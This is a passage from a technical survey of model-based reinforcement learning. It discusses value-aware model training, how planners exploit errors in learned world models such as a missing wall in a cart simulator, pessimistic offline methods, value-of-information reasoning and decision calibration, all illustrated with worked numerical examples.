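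Nikishin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the optimal action values. Their bound assumes a small value error and grows with 1/(1 − γ), while the bound for maximum likelihood assumes a small error in the probabilities and grows with 1/(1 − γ)². If the value error is as large as the error in the probabilities allows, the two bounds are the same. The slower growth is therefore an advantage only if training achieves a small value error without accurate probabilities.

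In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026) extended the method to teams of agents that see different parts of a situation and send each other messages. They estimated the effect of the inverse matrix with an iterative solver instead of leaving it out. On four maps of a StarCraft benchmark, their agents won 59% to 78% of games, compared with 45% to 65% for an earlier communication method and 31% to 52% for Nikishin and colleagues' method.

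The gain over Nikishin and colleagues' method includes the benefit of communication, and the new agents differ from the earlier communicating ones in several ways, so the results don't show how much training through the planner contributed. Amoh and colleagues also needed an extra loss to stop the critic from ignoring messages, because the network that produces the messages gets no training signal when the critic ignores them.

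### One objective for the model and the policy

Another possibility is to give the model and the policy the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues proposed this in *Mismatched No More* (2021). In its simplest form, and for positive returns, their bound is

$$\log\mathbb E_{P}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\log R+\sum_t\log\frac{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\Big]$$

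where R is the return of a whole trajectory. The left-hand side uses the real environment and the right-hand side uses the model. The sum on the right is a penalty for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. An agent can estimate it by training a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones. Improving either the model or the policy raises the same lower bound on the real return.

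The best model for this bound is usually not the most accurate one. Suppose an action returns 10 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an expected return of 5.5. A model with the true probabilities guarantees a return of only 3.2, while a model that puts the probability of success at 10/11 guarantees the full 5.5, because the penalty exactly cancels its overestimate. Without the penalty, an agent using the second model would expect a return of 9.2.

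### Predict, then optimise

Many decisions happen only once. A delivery company may predict travel times for every road and then choose the shortest route. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* by Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) is a standard reference for training predictors on the quality of such decisions. Let v(a) be the true value of option a, v̂(a) its predicted value, a\* the truly best option and â the one that looks best. The natural loss is the regret, v(a\*) − v(â), but it has the usual problem of staying constant until the choice changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a surrogate, written here for values instead of costs:

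$$\max_a\Big\{2\big[\hat v(a)-\hat v(a^*)\big]+v(a^*)-v(a)\Big\}$$

The surrogate is never smaller than the regret. When a = â, the first term is zero or positive, because â has the highest predicted value, and the rest is the regret. The surrogate is also convex in the predictions, so if the predictions are linear in the parameters, training has no bad local minima.

For the choice between L and R, the surrogate is 0 for models A and C and 1.8 for model B. Raising model B's value for L from 8.2 to 8.3 lowers the surrogate to 1.6, although the regret is still 1. The surrogate reaches zero once L's predicted lead is at least half of its true lead. It also does not penalise errors that favour the best action, whereas a squared error in the difference between L and R would.

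Two features of one-shot problems make this easier than reinforcement learning. The company can often find out afterwards how long every road took, including those it didn't use, whereas an agent sees only the result of the action it chose. Overestimating every route by ten minutes also does no harm, because there is no earlier decision for the error to affect. Amoh and colleagues add that existing methods mostly assume predictions don't influence the outcome. An agent's model, however, influences which states it visits and therefore which data it learns from next.

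### What each loss costs

| Training loss | Extra computation | Main risk in training | Reuse for other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | None | Irrelevant detail takes up capacity | Any reward or goal |
| Value-gradient weighting | One value gradient per transition | Early value estimates give the wrong weights | Works if the same dimensions matter |
| Model-advantage | Refitting values between model updates | Results vary from agent to agent | Depends on the current values |
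| Policy-gradient matching | Imagined trajectories and their gradients | The model needs updating as the policy changes | Depends on the current policy and reward |
| Training through the planner | Value training inside each model update, and second derivatives | Rough approximations to the gradient | Predictions may be meaningless for other rewards |
| Joint bound | A classifier trained alongside the model | The model and the classifier compete, which can be unstable | Depends on the reward |
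| Regret surrogate | Solving a decision problem for each example | Bad minima if the predictor is a neural network | Depends on the available options |

Losses closer to the final decision tend to need more computation and put weaker constraints on predictions that don't affect that decision. Nikishin and colleagues conjecture that their models could transfer to new tasks with the same dynamics. That seems doubtful for a model that leaves out the cart's velocity, unless velocity is also irrelevant to the new task.

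### The case for general prediction

An obvious alternative to all these methods is to train a larger model with maximum likelihood. Most of the clear gains from value-aware losses came with small networks or many irrelevant inputs. With full-sized networks, VaGraM did only about as well as maximum likelihood, both on Hopper and on the wider set of simulated robot tasks. If the model can represent everything that matters, there is less reason to accept unstable training and a model that suits only one reward.

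Dreamer is the best-known agent of this kind. It trains its model to reconstruct each image and predict the reward and the next latent state. Its model can learn from any recorded images, even if nothing in them earned a reward.

But predicting everything can hurt performance when the image contains irrelevant detail. In Tomar and colleagues' tests, no agent beat Dreamer when the background was plain, but their simple agent did considerably better than Dreamer when driving videos played in the background. When they told an agent which parts of the image mattered and had it reconstruct only those, it did well on every task but one. So reconstruction itself wasn't harmful, but agents normally aren't told what to reconstruct.

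A larger model could perhaps learn the videos too, but more capacity doesn't supply missing experience. Hansen and Wang's large model still made its errors mainly in situations it had rarely seen.

Prediction has a stronger advantage over value-aware losses when the agent must reach arbitrary goals. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM learn without rewards, and the user specifies a task by showing the agent an image of the goal. A value-aware loss would therefore have no value function to use, and training one for every possible goal would undermine the aim of learning a reward-free model that works for any goal.

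Even here, a loss can take planning into account. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) studies how such models should adapt when conditions change after training, such as when the image is darker or an object has a new shape. An earlier method, AdaJEPA, updates the model after each action to reduce its prediction error on recent transitions. The new method also reduces the planner's own cost, which is the average distance to the goal that the model predicts for the candidate plans. It does this by changing the model while keeping the plans fixed, so the model becomes more optimistic.

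Training a model to predict that the agent's plans will succeed can help because an agent learns only from actions it takes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pushing a block from the left won't move it. The agent never tries that push, so the model can predict everything the agent sees perfectly and still be wrong about the one action that would work. An optimistic model leads the agent to try the push, and if the push fails, the new observation corrects the model.

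Mete and colleagues first updated only the part of the model that predicts the next latent state. Across eight settings with changed conditions, the combined loss raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the prediction loss alone. When they also updated the image encoder, in seven settings, the gains were 13.5 and 7.5 points. The combined loss did not consistently lower prediction error on the transitions the agent experienced, so better predictions of those transitions don't explain the improvement.

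To check that optimism was responsible, they reversed the sign of the planning term, which made the model slightly pessimistic. On one PushT setting, the success rate was 44.7% with prediction alone, 76.0% with the optimistic term, and 32.7% with the sign reversed.

For two of the three models, the extra term made each round of planning and adaptation 5% to 16% longer. For DINO-WM, it raised the time from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds, or to 3.3 seconds when using only the 30 best candidate plans.

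Both methods made the agent 3 to 4 points worse at TwoRoom with altered images, and Mete and colleagues don't know why the benefit depends on the task. Their approach also relies on the agent being able to try again after a plan fails. In these simulations a failed push uses up one of thirty attempts, but an optimistic model would be poorly suited to tasks where the first mistake could do serious harm.

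## Planners that seek out model errors, and tests that miss them

Mete and colleagues made their models optimistic on purpose, but a planner can also produce optimism by accident. It picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the model overrates.

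### How searching makes small errors count

Suppose a planner compares plans that are all truly worth 10, using a model whose errors in predicting their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest one. That prediction averages 11.5 with ten plans, 12.5 with a hundred and 13.2 with a thousand. The agent gets 10 whichever plan it carries out, so the errors do no harm when these plans are its only options. But if it gave up a guaranteed reward of 11 to carry out one of them, it would lose 1.

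The harm is greater when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose half the plans are familiar and worth 10, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half are unfamiliar and worth 8, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans of each kind | Chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.05 |
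| 10 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.0 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. With one plan of each kind, its errors hardly ever change the decision, but with a thousand of each, they almost always do. Whether an agent can ignore an error therefore depends partly on how many alternatives its planner considers. Checking the average error on randomly chosen plans wouldn't reveal the problem, because that average is zero for both kinds.

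Real errors are correlated. A model that overrates one plan usually overrates similar plans, so a thousand similar candidates may give the planner only a few independent chances to find a large error. Planning can still go wrong this way in practice. When Chang and colleagues added a planner to MR.Q, it hurt performance by choosing actions whose values the agent overestimated.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

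*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, defines model exploitation through the ranking of policies. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

In the choice between L and R, model B is exploitable because it ranks R above L. Model C isn't, although its value errors are larger. But if the agent can also stop before this choice and collect 7, model C ranks stopping above continuing to L, so it becomes exploitable too.

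The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. If neither the model nor the environment gives every policy in the set the same value, the model either ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does or ranks at least one pair in reverse. Such a model cannot rate two policies as equal when one is better without reversing another pair.

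For each policy, the proof compares the direction of change in action probabilities that raises the real value fastest with the direction that raises the model's value fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the set, some small change to the policy raises the real value and lowers the model's, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere in the set, they must agree for all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. The model then ranks every policy correctly.

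Comparing only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

But a planner can still choose well when its model reverses the order of two policies. The vacuum's model fitted by counting puts the chance of running flat at 0.55 instead of 0.5. Suppose one policy always cleans, while another docks on a low battery and cleans only 15% of the time on a high one. Starting from a high battery, the first is really worth 1.58 and the second 1.41, but in the model they are worth 1.21 and 1.41. This reversal makes the model exploitable, but the best policy, worth 6.9, is the same in the model as in reality, so a planner that uses this model still finds it.

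A planner needs only the top of the ranking to be right, and misordering nearly equal policies loses little reward. The theorem shows that most imperfect models rank some policies incorrectly, but it gives little information about how much reward a typical planner loses.

The theorem doesn't cover planners that compare only a finite list of policies, but that doesn't make them safe. Model B reverses the ranking of L and R even when they are the only two policies on the list. For flawed *reward functions*, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies has some reward function that ranks them differently from the true reward function without reversing any pair, for example by treating two of them as equal.

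*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee doesn't carry over to models. In its counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, another never earns any, and a third earns it in only one of two states. Every possible model ranks these three policies in the same order, so there is no cautious model with a different ranking. The example itself is harmless because no model can get the ranking wrong. It is still an open question which conditions would guarantee a cautious model for a finite list of policies.

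### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Since many reversals are trivial, the paper also defines a looser notion. A model is *ε-exploitable* if one policy is better by more than ε in reality while the other is better by more than ε in the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. Then the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if

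$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability and the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, so γ can be at most about 0.909. With the same tolerance, a horizon of 101 requires a model that misplaces at most 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far requires a limit on misplaced probability that is a hundred times smaller.

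The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, and H is the horizon at which their bound on the value error reaches ε. A reversal of more than ε on both sides requires the two policies' value errors to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of the errors must exceed ε. Within the safe horizon, the agent can still lose more than ε, but at most 2ε. With ε = 1, for example, a policy could be better by 1.9 in reality and worse by 0.05 in the model, which doesn't count as a reversal of more than 1 on both sides.

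Actual reversals can be much smaller than the formula allows. The paper compares the two in an environment with three states and γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10. One model misplaced up to 81% of the probability, but its largest reversal was 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. Another misplaced up to 64%, and its largest reversal was 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.52. A third misplaced up to 14% and ranked all the tested policies correctly. The comparison included only policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state, so the largest reversal over all policies could be bigger.

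Because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, a single completely wrong transition raises it to 1. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε, even if the model is perfect everywhere else.

### A model with a missing wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies what planners do with models that are exact except for one missing rule. The models are programs. In this approach, a language model writes code that simulates the environment, and the developer accepts the code if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

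The simplest test environment is a cart on a straight track. The agent starts near position 0 and pushes left or right for 80 steps. It earns about 0.3 per step to the left of −6 and would earn about 1 per step to the right of 12, but a wall blocks the way and stops any cart that hits it. The planner generates about 200 sequences of pushes, runs each through the model for 40 steps, carries out the first push of the best one, and plans again. With the true rules as its model, the planner sends the cart left and earns 17.8 on average.

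Aguilar Martín then removed the wall from the program and changed nothing else. The acceptance test compares the program with reality on N runs of random pushes. If one random run touches the wall with probability r, the program passes with probability

$$(1-r)^N$$

Moving the wall further away makes contact rarer without making the planner's mistake much less costly:

| Wall position | Chance that a random run touches the wall | Chance of passing 40 runs | Return without the wall in the model |
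|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

With the wall at 10, even 100 test runs would miss it about 79% of the time. Detecting it with 95% probability takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0024), or about 1,250 runs.

The planner, by contrast, hit the wall in every episode at every position tested. From the start, the faulty model predicts a return of 8.3 over the next 40 steps for going right and 5.7 for going left. After the cart drives into the wall and stops, the planner searches again with the same model, in which the way is still clear, so it keeps pushing right until the episode ends. Replanning can correct for many small errors, but not this one, because the model never changes. A single run with the planner in control would have exposed the error, while a hundred random runs would probably miss it.

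Aguilar Martín also tested a model whose only error was to double the cart's drag. It failed all 300 of the 40-run tests, yet the agent got exactly as much reward with it as with the true model. The model with no wall at position 8 passed 67% of such tests, but the agent lost nearly all its reward by using it. Making the test stricter about small discrepancies doesn't help, because this model makes no error until a run touches the wall. The missed key pickup in Wang and colleagues' gridworld went undetected for a similar reason.

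Programs are especially prone to this failure because deleting one rule leaves the others exact. Smooth models have to spread a large error over some of the surrounding states, which makes it easier to detect. When Aguilar Martín fitted a linear model to 3,200 transitions that included four wall contacts, those four raised the model's largest error elsewhere from almost zero to 0.012. That was enough to fail a test with a tolerance of 0.01, although the model still predicted that the cart would go through the wall.

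### What the planner asks the model

The effect of a missing wall also depends on the planner. Aguilar Martín gave the same faulty models to a planner that uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best-scoring sequences, much as TD-MPC2's planner does. On the cart, this planner earned exactly the same reward with the faulty model as with the true one at all five wall positions tested. With the wall at 4, only 0.6% of the sequences it simulated at the start crossed the wall, compared with 25% for the original planner. It did not pursue the imaginary reward because it never found it.

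This planner had no information about the wall either. The same narrow search can also miss real rewards. In another environment, where the agent swings a pendulum that has a hard stop, it earned at most 16.5 with the true model, compared with 20.1 for the original planner. Aguilar Martín tested only one setting of the method, so a wider search might have fallen into the trap.

A general bound explains the difference. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, replacing the true model with a faulty one changes the expected return by at most the probability that the planner ever consults the model where it is wrong. If the planner never does, it gets the same predictions from both models and acts the same way. A high probability doesn't imply a large change in return, because a planner can consult the faulty part of a model often and still choose well.

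Random tests provide some assurance about smooth models. With 95% confidence, 40 random runs of the cart can rule out an error as large as the one caused by the missing wall in a region near the start, provided that predictions don't change too abruptly from one state to the next. But only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in that region, so the test provides almost no information about the predictions that the planner uses. Even within that region, the guarantee wouldn't cover the real wall, because the wall changes the cart's speed abruptly.

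These environments are deterministic, and Aguilar Martín designed them with a tempting reward behind a rarely touched obstacle. They show how badly a random test can fail, but not how often real environments have this structure. The loss is also easy to exaggerate. With the wall at 8, the trapped planner earned less on average than random pushing over 100 episodes, but only because a few random runs were very lucky. The planner did better in 86 of the 100 episodes.

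### What language models repaired from data

In those tests the wall was missing by design. Aguilar Martín also asked GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it to write the programs, giving them a sample of 40 random runs and a description that left out the wall. If a program failed to reproduce the sample, the language model received the failures and tried again.

For the cart with its wall at 8, 20 of 40 separate samples contained no wall contact. All 20 led to programs without a wall, which passed the test and trapped the planner. Revision could not have helped, because programs with and without the wall fit such a sample equally well. A language model might guess that there is a wall, but nothing in the sample would show whether the guess is right.

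When the sample did contain a contact, the language models usually worked out the rule. For the cart's wall and the pendulum's stop, which each depend on a single number, they wrote the rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts. Some attempts used the same sample, so they weren't fully independent. On 50 of the 56 samples, every attempt succeeded.

Two of the six failures were patches that worked only near the observed contacts, and the test rejected them. The other four had the pendulum's correct stop but also an invented one on the opposite side. Nothing in their samples contradicted the invented stop, so all four passed. When Aguilar Martín later tested these four on fresh samples, only one failed.

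Two-dimensional regions were much harder. In a third environment, an object moves around a plane with two sticky patches and freezes when it reaches the edge of one. Across 156 attempts with round or square patches, some with extra guidance and three times the budget, the language models never recovered the rule. With round patches, they most often wrote a straight boundary instead. In the main experiment, the test rejected every program whose sample included a patch contact, so these failures left the agent without an accepted model but didn't mislead it.

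Missing evidence doesn't fully explain the failure. An ordinary least-squares circle fit found the near patch's centre and radius accurately from 12 of 20 samples. When GPT-5.4 was told that the patches were circles and where their centres were, it worked out the radius in 20 of 20 attempts, but when it was told only that they were circles, it succeeded in none. The hard part seems to be locating the region. Newer language models may well do better, but they would still need a sample that contains a contact.

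### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to plan less far ahead. The safe-horizon formula supports this, as does a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and co-authors that agents with little data should plan over shorter horizons. The cart example shows how this can work. At full thrust from position 0, the cart needs 22 steps to reach the small reward and 33 to reach the imaginary large one. A planner that looked 25 steps ahead would find only the small reward, so it would go left and never reach the wall. But if the wall weren't there, it would miss the larger reward. The worst-case formula is far more restrictive than a 25-step limit, since with a tolerance of 1 it would allow an effective horizon of only 2.

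Many agents use short *rollouts*, running the model for only a few steps at a time from states in the data. This keeps transition errors from building up, but the agent depends more on its value estimates, because a value function has to account for the rewards after each rollout ends.

Another approach is to penalise plans whose values are uncertain. With 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar plans, subtracting one standard deviation from each prediction cuts the chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan from nearly 100% to about 47%, and subtracting two cuts it to about 2%. But the penalty depends on the agent estimating its uncertainty accurately. If it estimates the standard deviation for unfamiliar plans as 0.3 instead of 1, a penalty of two standard deviations still leaves a 96% chance of choosing one.

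Qiao, Lyu and colleagues warn in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable. Agents often estimate uncertainty by measuring how much several models disagree, but if all the models lack the same wall, they won't disagree about it. Evers and colleagues' penalty for disagreement helped on only some tasks.

An agent can also stay close to the situations in its data. MOReL, a method from 2020, adds an inescapable state to the model and sends the agent there whenever it tries a transition for which the model's predictions are too uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that this gives strong guarantees about how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. MuZero's policy prior has a similar but milder effect. Both can make the agent miss a much better plan.

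### Training a model to be pessimistic about values

Caution matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test a promising plan before acting. One approach treats learning as a game against the model, in which the agent looks for the policy with the highest value in the worst model that is still reasonably consistent with the recordings. RAMBO, a popular version from 2022, trains its model both to fit the data and to lower the value of the agent's current policy, with a weight λ on the second aim.

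Qiao and colleagues found that RAMBO's pessimism weight λ was very hard to set. On recordings of the half-cheetah task, weights of 0, 0.0003 (the value RAMBO's designers had used) and 0.005 gave similar value estimates, so the pessimism had little effect. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell without limit, and at 0.1 the training gradients also exploded.

Their own method, ROMI, builds the pessimism into a value-aware loss. For a recorded transition to s′, the loss is

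$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat s\sim\hat P}\big[\hat V(\hat s)\big]-\min_{d(\tilde s,\,s')\le\xi}\hat V(\tilde s)\Big)^2$$

The model's expected next value has to match the lowest value within a distance ξ of the state that actually followed. With ξ = 0, this is the loss from Iterative VAML. Suppose the vacuum ends up 10 centimetres from a staircase, in a position worth 6, and falling down the stairs is worth 0. With ξ at 5 centimetres, the target is about 6, but with ξ at 20 centimetres it is 0, so plans that pass this close to the stairs look bad. The designer can adjust the pessimism gradually by changing ξ.

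In practice, Qiao and colleagues add random noise to the recorded next state several times and take the lowest value among the resulting states. Some of these states may be impossible, so the lowest value may be arbitrary. The loss also doesn't account for any danger more than ξ away from the recorded next state.

ROMI uses this loss indirectly, to weight the training data. To keep predictions realistic over several imagined steps, it trains the model by maximum likelihood to predict the recorded next states. A second network sets the weight of each recorded transition so that the trained model has a low pessimistic value loss. Like Nikishin and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues use implicit differentiation to calculate how changing the weights would affect the trained model.

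Qiao and colleagues report that ROMI did significantly better than RAMBO on D4RL and NeoRL, two standard collections of recordings. On the datasets where RAMBO usually does badly, ROMI also matched or beat other leading methods. These results are encouraging for value-aware training, which had often disappointed in other agents, but the comparison with other methods is weaker evidence because it is limited to those datasets.

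### Learning from a failed prediction

None of these precautions reveal that a wall exists, but the agent can find out by hitting it. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that compares each prediction with what happens. When they differ, the planner marks the position that the model wrongly predicted and cuts off any later imagined path at that mark, so the path earns no reward beyond it.

On the cart and the pendulum, one collision stopped the planner from aiming for the imaginary reward. With the wall at 2, the cart's return rose from almost nothing to about 12.8. With the wall at 10, it rose only from 0.9 to 3.9, because the cart took 29 of its 80 steps to reach the wall and then had to travel back.

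The method was less reliable with the sticky patches. With the patches at their farthest setting, the object was still stuck at the end of 7 of 20 episodes. Once the object was frozen against an edge with a mark just ahead, the planner cut off every path at the first step and chose the one that ended farthest from the mark. On a track, moving away from the mark means moving away from the wall, but on a plane, a path straight through the patch can end just as far from the mark as a path around it, so the planner kept pushing into the patch.

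## Deciding whether an unexamined error can be ignored

The cart's planner detected the missing wall only when the cart drove into it. A developer would rather know in advance which errors could do harm. But to tell whether an error affects decisions, the developer needs the true values, and the agent computes its values with the same model whose errors are in doubt.

Suppose the robot vacuum's model wrongly puts the penalty for running flat at 0 instead of 4. The vacuum would then clean on a low battery whatever the chance of running flat, so an error in that chance looks harmless. But with the true penalty, the right choice depends on whether the chance is above or below about 0.11. Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty when estimating relevance with a learned model.

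### Measuring value errors without the true values

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove an identity that gets round part of this problem. For a policy π that runs for H steps without discounting, the difference between its true value J and its value in the model Ĵ is

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\big[\,r-\hat r+(P-\hat P)\hat V_{t+1}\big]$$

The agent already has the values V̂ because they come from the model, whereas Jamieson's relation requires the true values. The average is over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the real environment.

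A discounted version of the identity applies to the vacuum. Suppose its model puts the chance of running flat at 0.05 instead of 0.5. The vacuum then always cleans, and it estimates the value of a low battery at 8.0. After each hour of cleaning on a low battery, it can compare that estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This sum is 0.2 above the estimate if the battery stays low and 3.8 below it if the battery runs flat, for an average shortfall of 1.8. Starting from a low battery, the vacuum spends 4.6 discounted hours cleaning on a low battery, so the total error is 8.3 and the true value is −0.3.

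The vacuum can find this error because it cleans on a low battery. If its model had overestimated the risk instead, the vacuum would always dock and never get evidence of the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues prove that more experience of this sort may never reveal whether a loss comes from the planner or the model. Suppose an agent earns c less than the best possible reward. The loss may come from the planner, which would have chosen badly even with a perfect model, or from errors in the model. They construct environments that differ only in what an untried action does. The agent's record is the same in all of them, but the planner's share of the loss ranges from none to all. No method that uses only the record can guarantee an average error below c/2 in estimating that share, which is the error it would get by always attributing half the loss to each. In 400 pairs of simulated environments,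 testing the untried action raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50.25% to 100%.

### Errors with a known limit

Developers may know an upper limit on the size of an unexamined error, only suspect that the error exists, or never have thought of it.

A limit makes the decision fairly simple. Zhu and colleagues' agent has a reference behaviour and considers changes that its model recommends. Let S be the estimated advantage of a change according to the model, B a limit on how far model error could distort that advantage, and ξ a limit on the error in estimating S. The agent adopts the change only if

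$$S-B-\xi>0$$

If S is 3, B is 2 and ξ is 0.5, the agent adopts the change. If B is 2.8 instead, the agent keeps its reference behaviour and gathers more evidence about the model. This rule is the action-gap condition with a measured limit in place of the unknown errors.

A worst-case bound is one way to get B. In a ten-step task with known rewards between 0 and 1, a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability estimates each action value to within 0.45. A new action's estimated value must therefore exceed the reference action's by more than 0.9.

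Another way to set B is to measure the real advantage of a sample of proposed changes and choose a value that covers, say, 95% of the errors. This usually gives a tighter limit, but it assumes that future proposals resemble the sample. Because the remaining 5% is a share of all proposals, up to half of the changes the agent adopts could be harmful if it adopts only one proposal in ten.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed to certify an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so an advantage half as large requires about four times as many. But a wrong choice between two nearly equal options does little harm, so it often makes sense to leave such cases unresolved and keep the reference behaviour.

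In tests on small simulated environments, the rule cut the share of harmful changes from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 proposals. Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on an agent that uses a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to call software tools. On average over three benchmarks, the agent succeeded 63% of the time on its own, 51% when it always followed the world model's suggestions, and 92% with the rule. This agent relied on limits calibrated from a sample of requests, so it could do worse on requests unlike those.

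### Errors the developer suspects

Often we don't know a limit on the error and only suspect that some detail might be wrong. In decision theory, the standard way to decide whether to check is to calculate the *value of information*, which is the expected payoff from deciding after the check minus the expected payoff from deciding now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this method in the early 1960s, and Ronald Howard gave it a well-known treatment in 1966.

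Suppose option A pays 5. Option B pays 8, unless an unchecked detail turns out to be true, in which case it pays much less. The check always gives the right answer:

| Chance the detail is true | B's payoff if it is | Choice without checking | Expected payoff without checking | Expected payoff with a free check | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | B | 7.92 | 7.97 | 0.05 |
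| 0.01 | −1,000 | A | 5 | 7.97 | 2.97 |

In the first row, the agent should check if checking lowers its return by less than 1.0. In the second, it should check only if the reduction is close to zero. The detail is just as unlikely in the third row, but the possible loss is so large that an agent that can't check should avoid B. A check is worth 2.97 there because it nearly always shows that B is safe, so the agent can choose it.

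An imperfect check is worth less. If it detects the detail 90% of the time when the detail is true, its value in the third row falls to 1.97. If it detects the detail only 9% of the time, as 40 random runs do when the cart's wall is at its farthest position, passing the check hardly changes the odds. The agent should then choose A whether or not the check detects the detail, so the check is worth nothing.

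Considering details one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose B yields no reward if any of 100 independent details is true, and each has a 1% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is then 63%, so the agent should choose A. Checking a single detail can't change that choice, so each check looks worthless on its own, even though checking all 100 is worth 1.1.

The calculation is still circular because it relies on the agent's own estimates of the probabilities and payoffs, which may be wrong. If the true chance in the first row is 0.2 but the agent estimates it at 0.01, the agent will value the check at 0.05 instead of 1.0 and probably skip it.

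### Errors nobody has thought of

The value of information is a sum over possibilities that someone has listed. An error that isn't on the list is assigned no probability or payoff, so it contributes nothing to the sum, however much harm it could do. An agent using one of the programs that left out the cart's wall would have had no reason to calculate the value of checking for the wall.

The developer could add an entry for "something else", but its probability would be a guess. If the worst case is a loss of 1,000, the agent should choose B when that probability is below about 0.3% and A when it is above. Records of past outcomes are unlikely to show whether the probability of an unimagined event is above or below that threshold, and the developer has no specific check to carry out.

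Even without a list, an agent can take precautions such as staying close to familiar situations, preferring actions it can undo, and watching for failed predictions. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), places agents that revise their own models after failed predictions at the highest of three levels of capability. But revision starts only after something has gone wrong, so it helps most when the first failure does little harm.

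### Predictions for many decision-makers

Another approach is to guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless for a whole class of decisions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a company that sells predictions of skin disease to hospitals whose treatments and costs differ. The company doesn't know which decisions the hospitals will make.

Let p̂(X) be the predicted probabilities for a patient X, Y the patient's true condition, and Ŷ a condition drawn at random from the prediction. A hospital has a loss function ℓ and a rule δ that turns predictions into one of K actions. The predictor is *decision calibrated* if

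$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

for every loss function with K actions and every rule that is optimal for some such loss. In other words, each hospital can correctly work out its average loss from the predictions alone.

A hospital therefore can't do better by using a rule designed for someone else's losses. Its own rule has the lowest predicted loss, and the predicted losses of all these rules are correct, so its own rule also has the lowest true loss.

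Full calibration, in which every predicted set of probabilities matches the real frequencies, would serve all decision-makers, but the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. For a fixed number of actions, K, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm needs only polynomially many examples. It looks for a way to divide the predictions among the K actions that leaves large average errors within the groups, corrects each group by its average error, and repeats until no such division remains.

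On images of skin lesions, adjusting a model for decision calibration brought the predicted losses much closer to the real ones but improved the decisions only slightly. The gains were smaller on everyday images in 1,000 classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that although the method needs few examples, checking for decision calibration can take an impractical amount of computation, even with only two actions.

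The guarantee holds on average, not for each individual, so a predictor that gives everyone the population average is always decision calibrated. Suppose a hospital treats anyone whose chance of disease is above 20%, and the predictor gives every patient 30%. If the true chance is 50% for half of the patients and 10% for the rest, 30% is the correct average, but the half with a 10% chance get a treatment they shouldn't.

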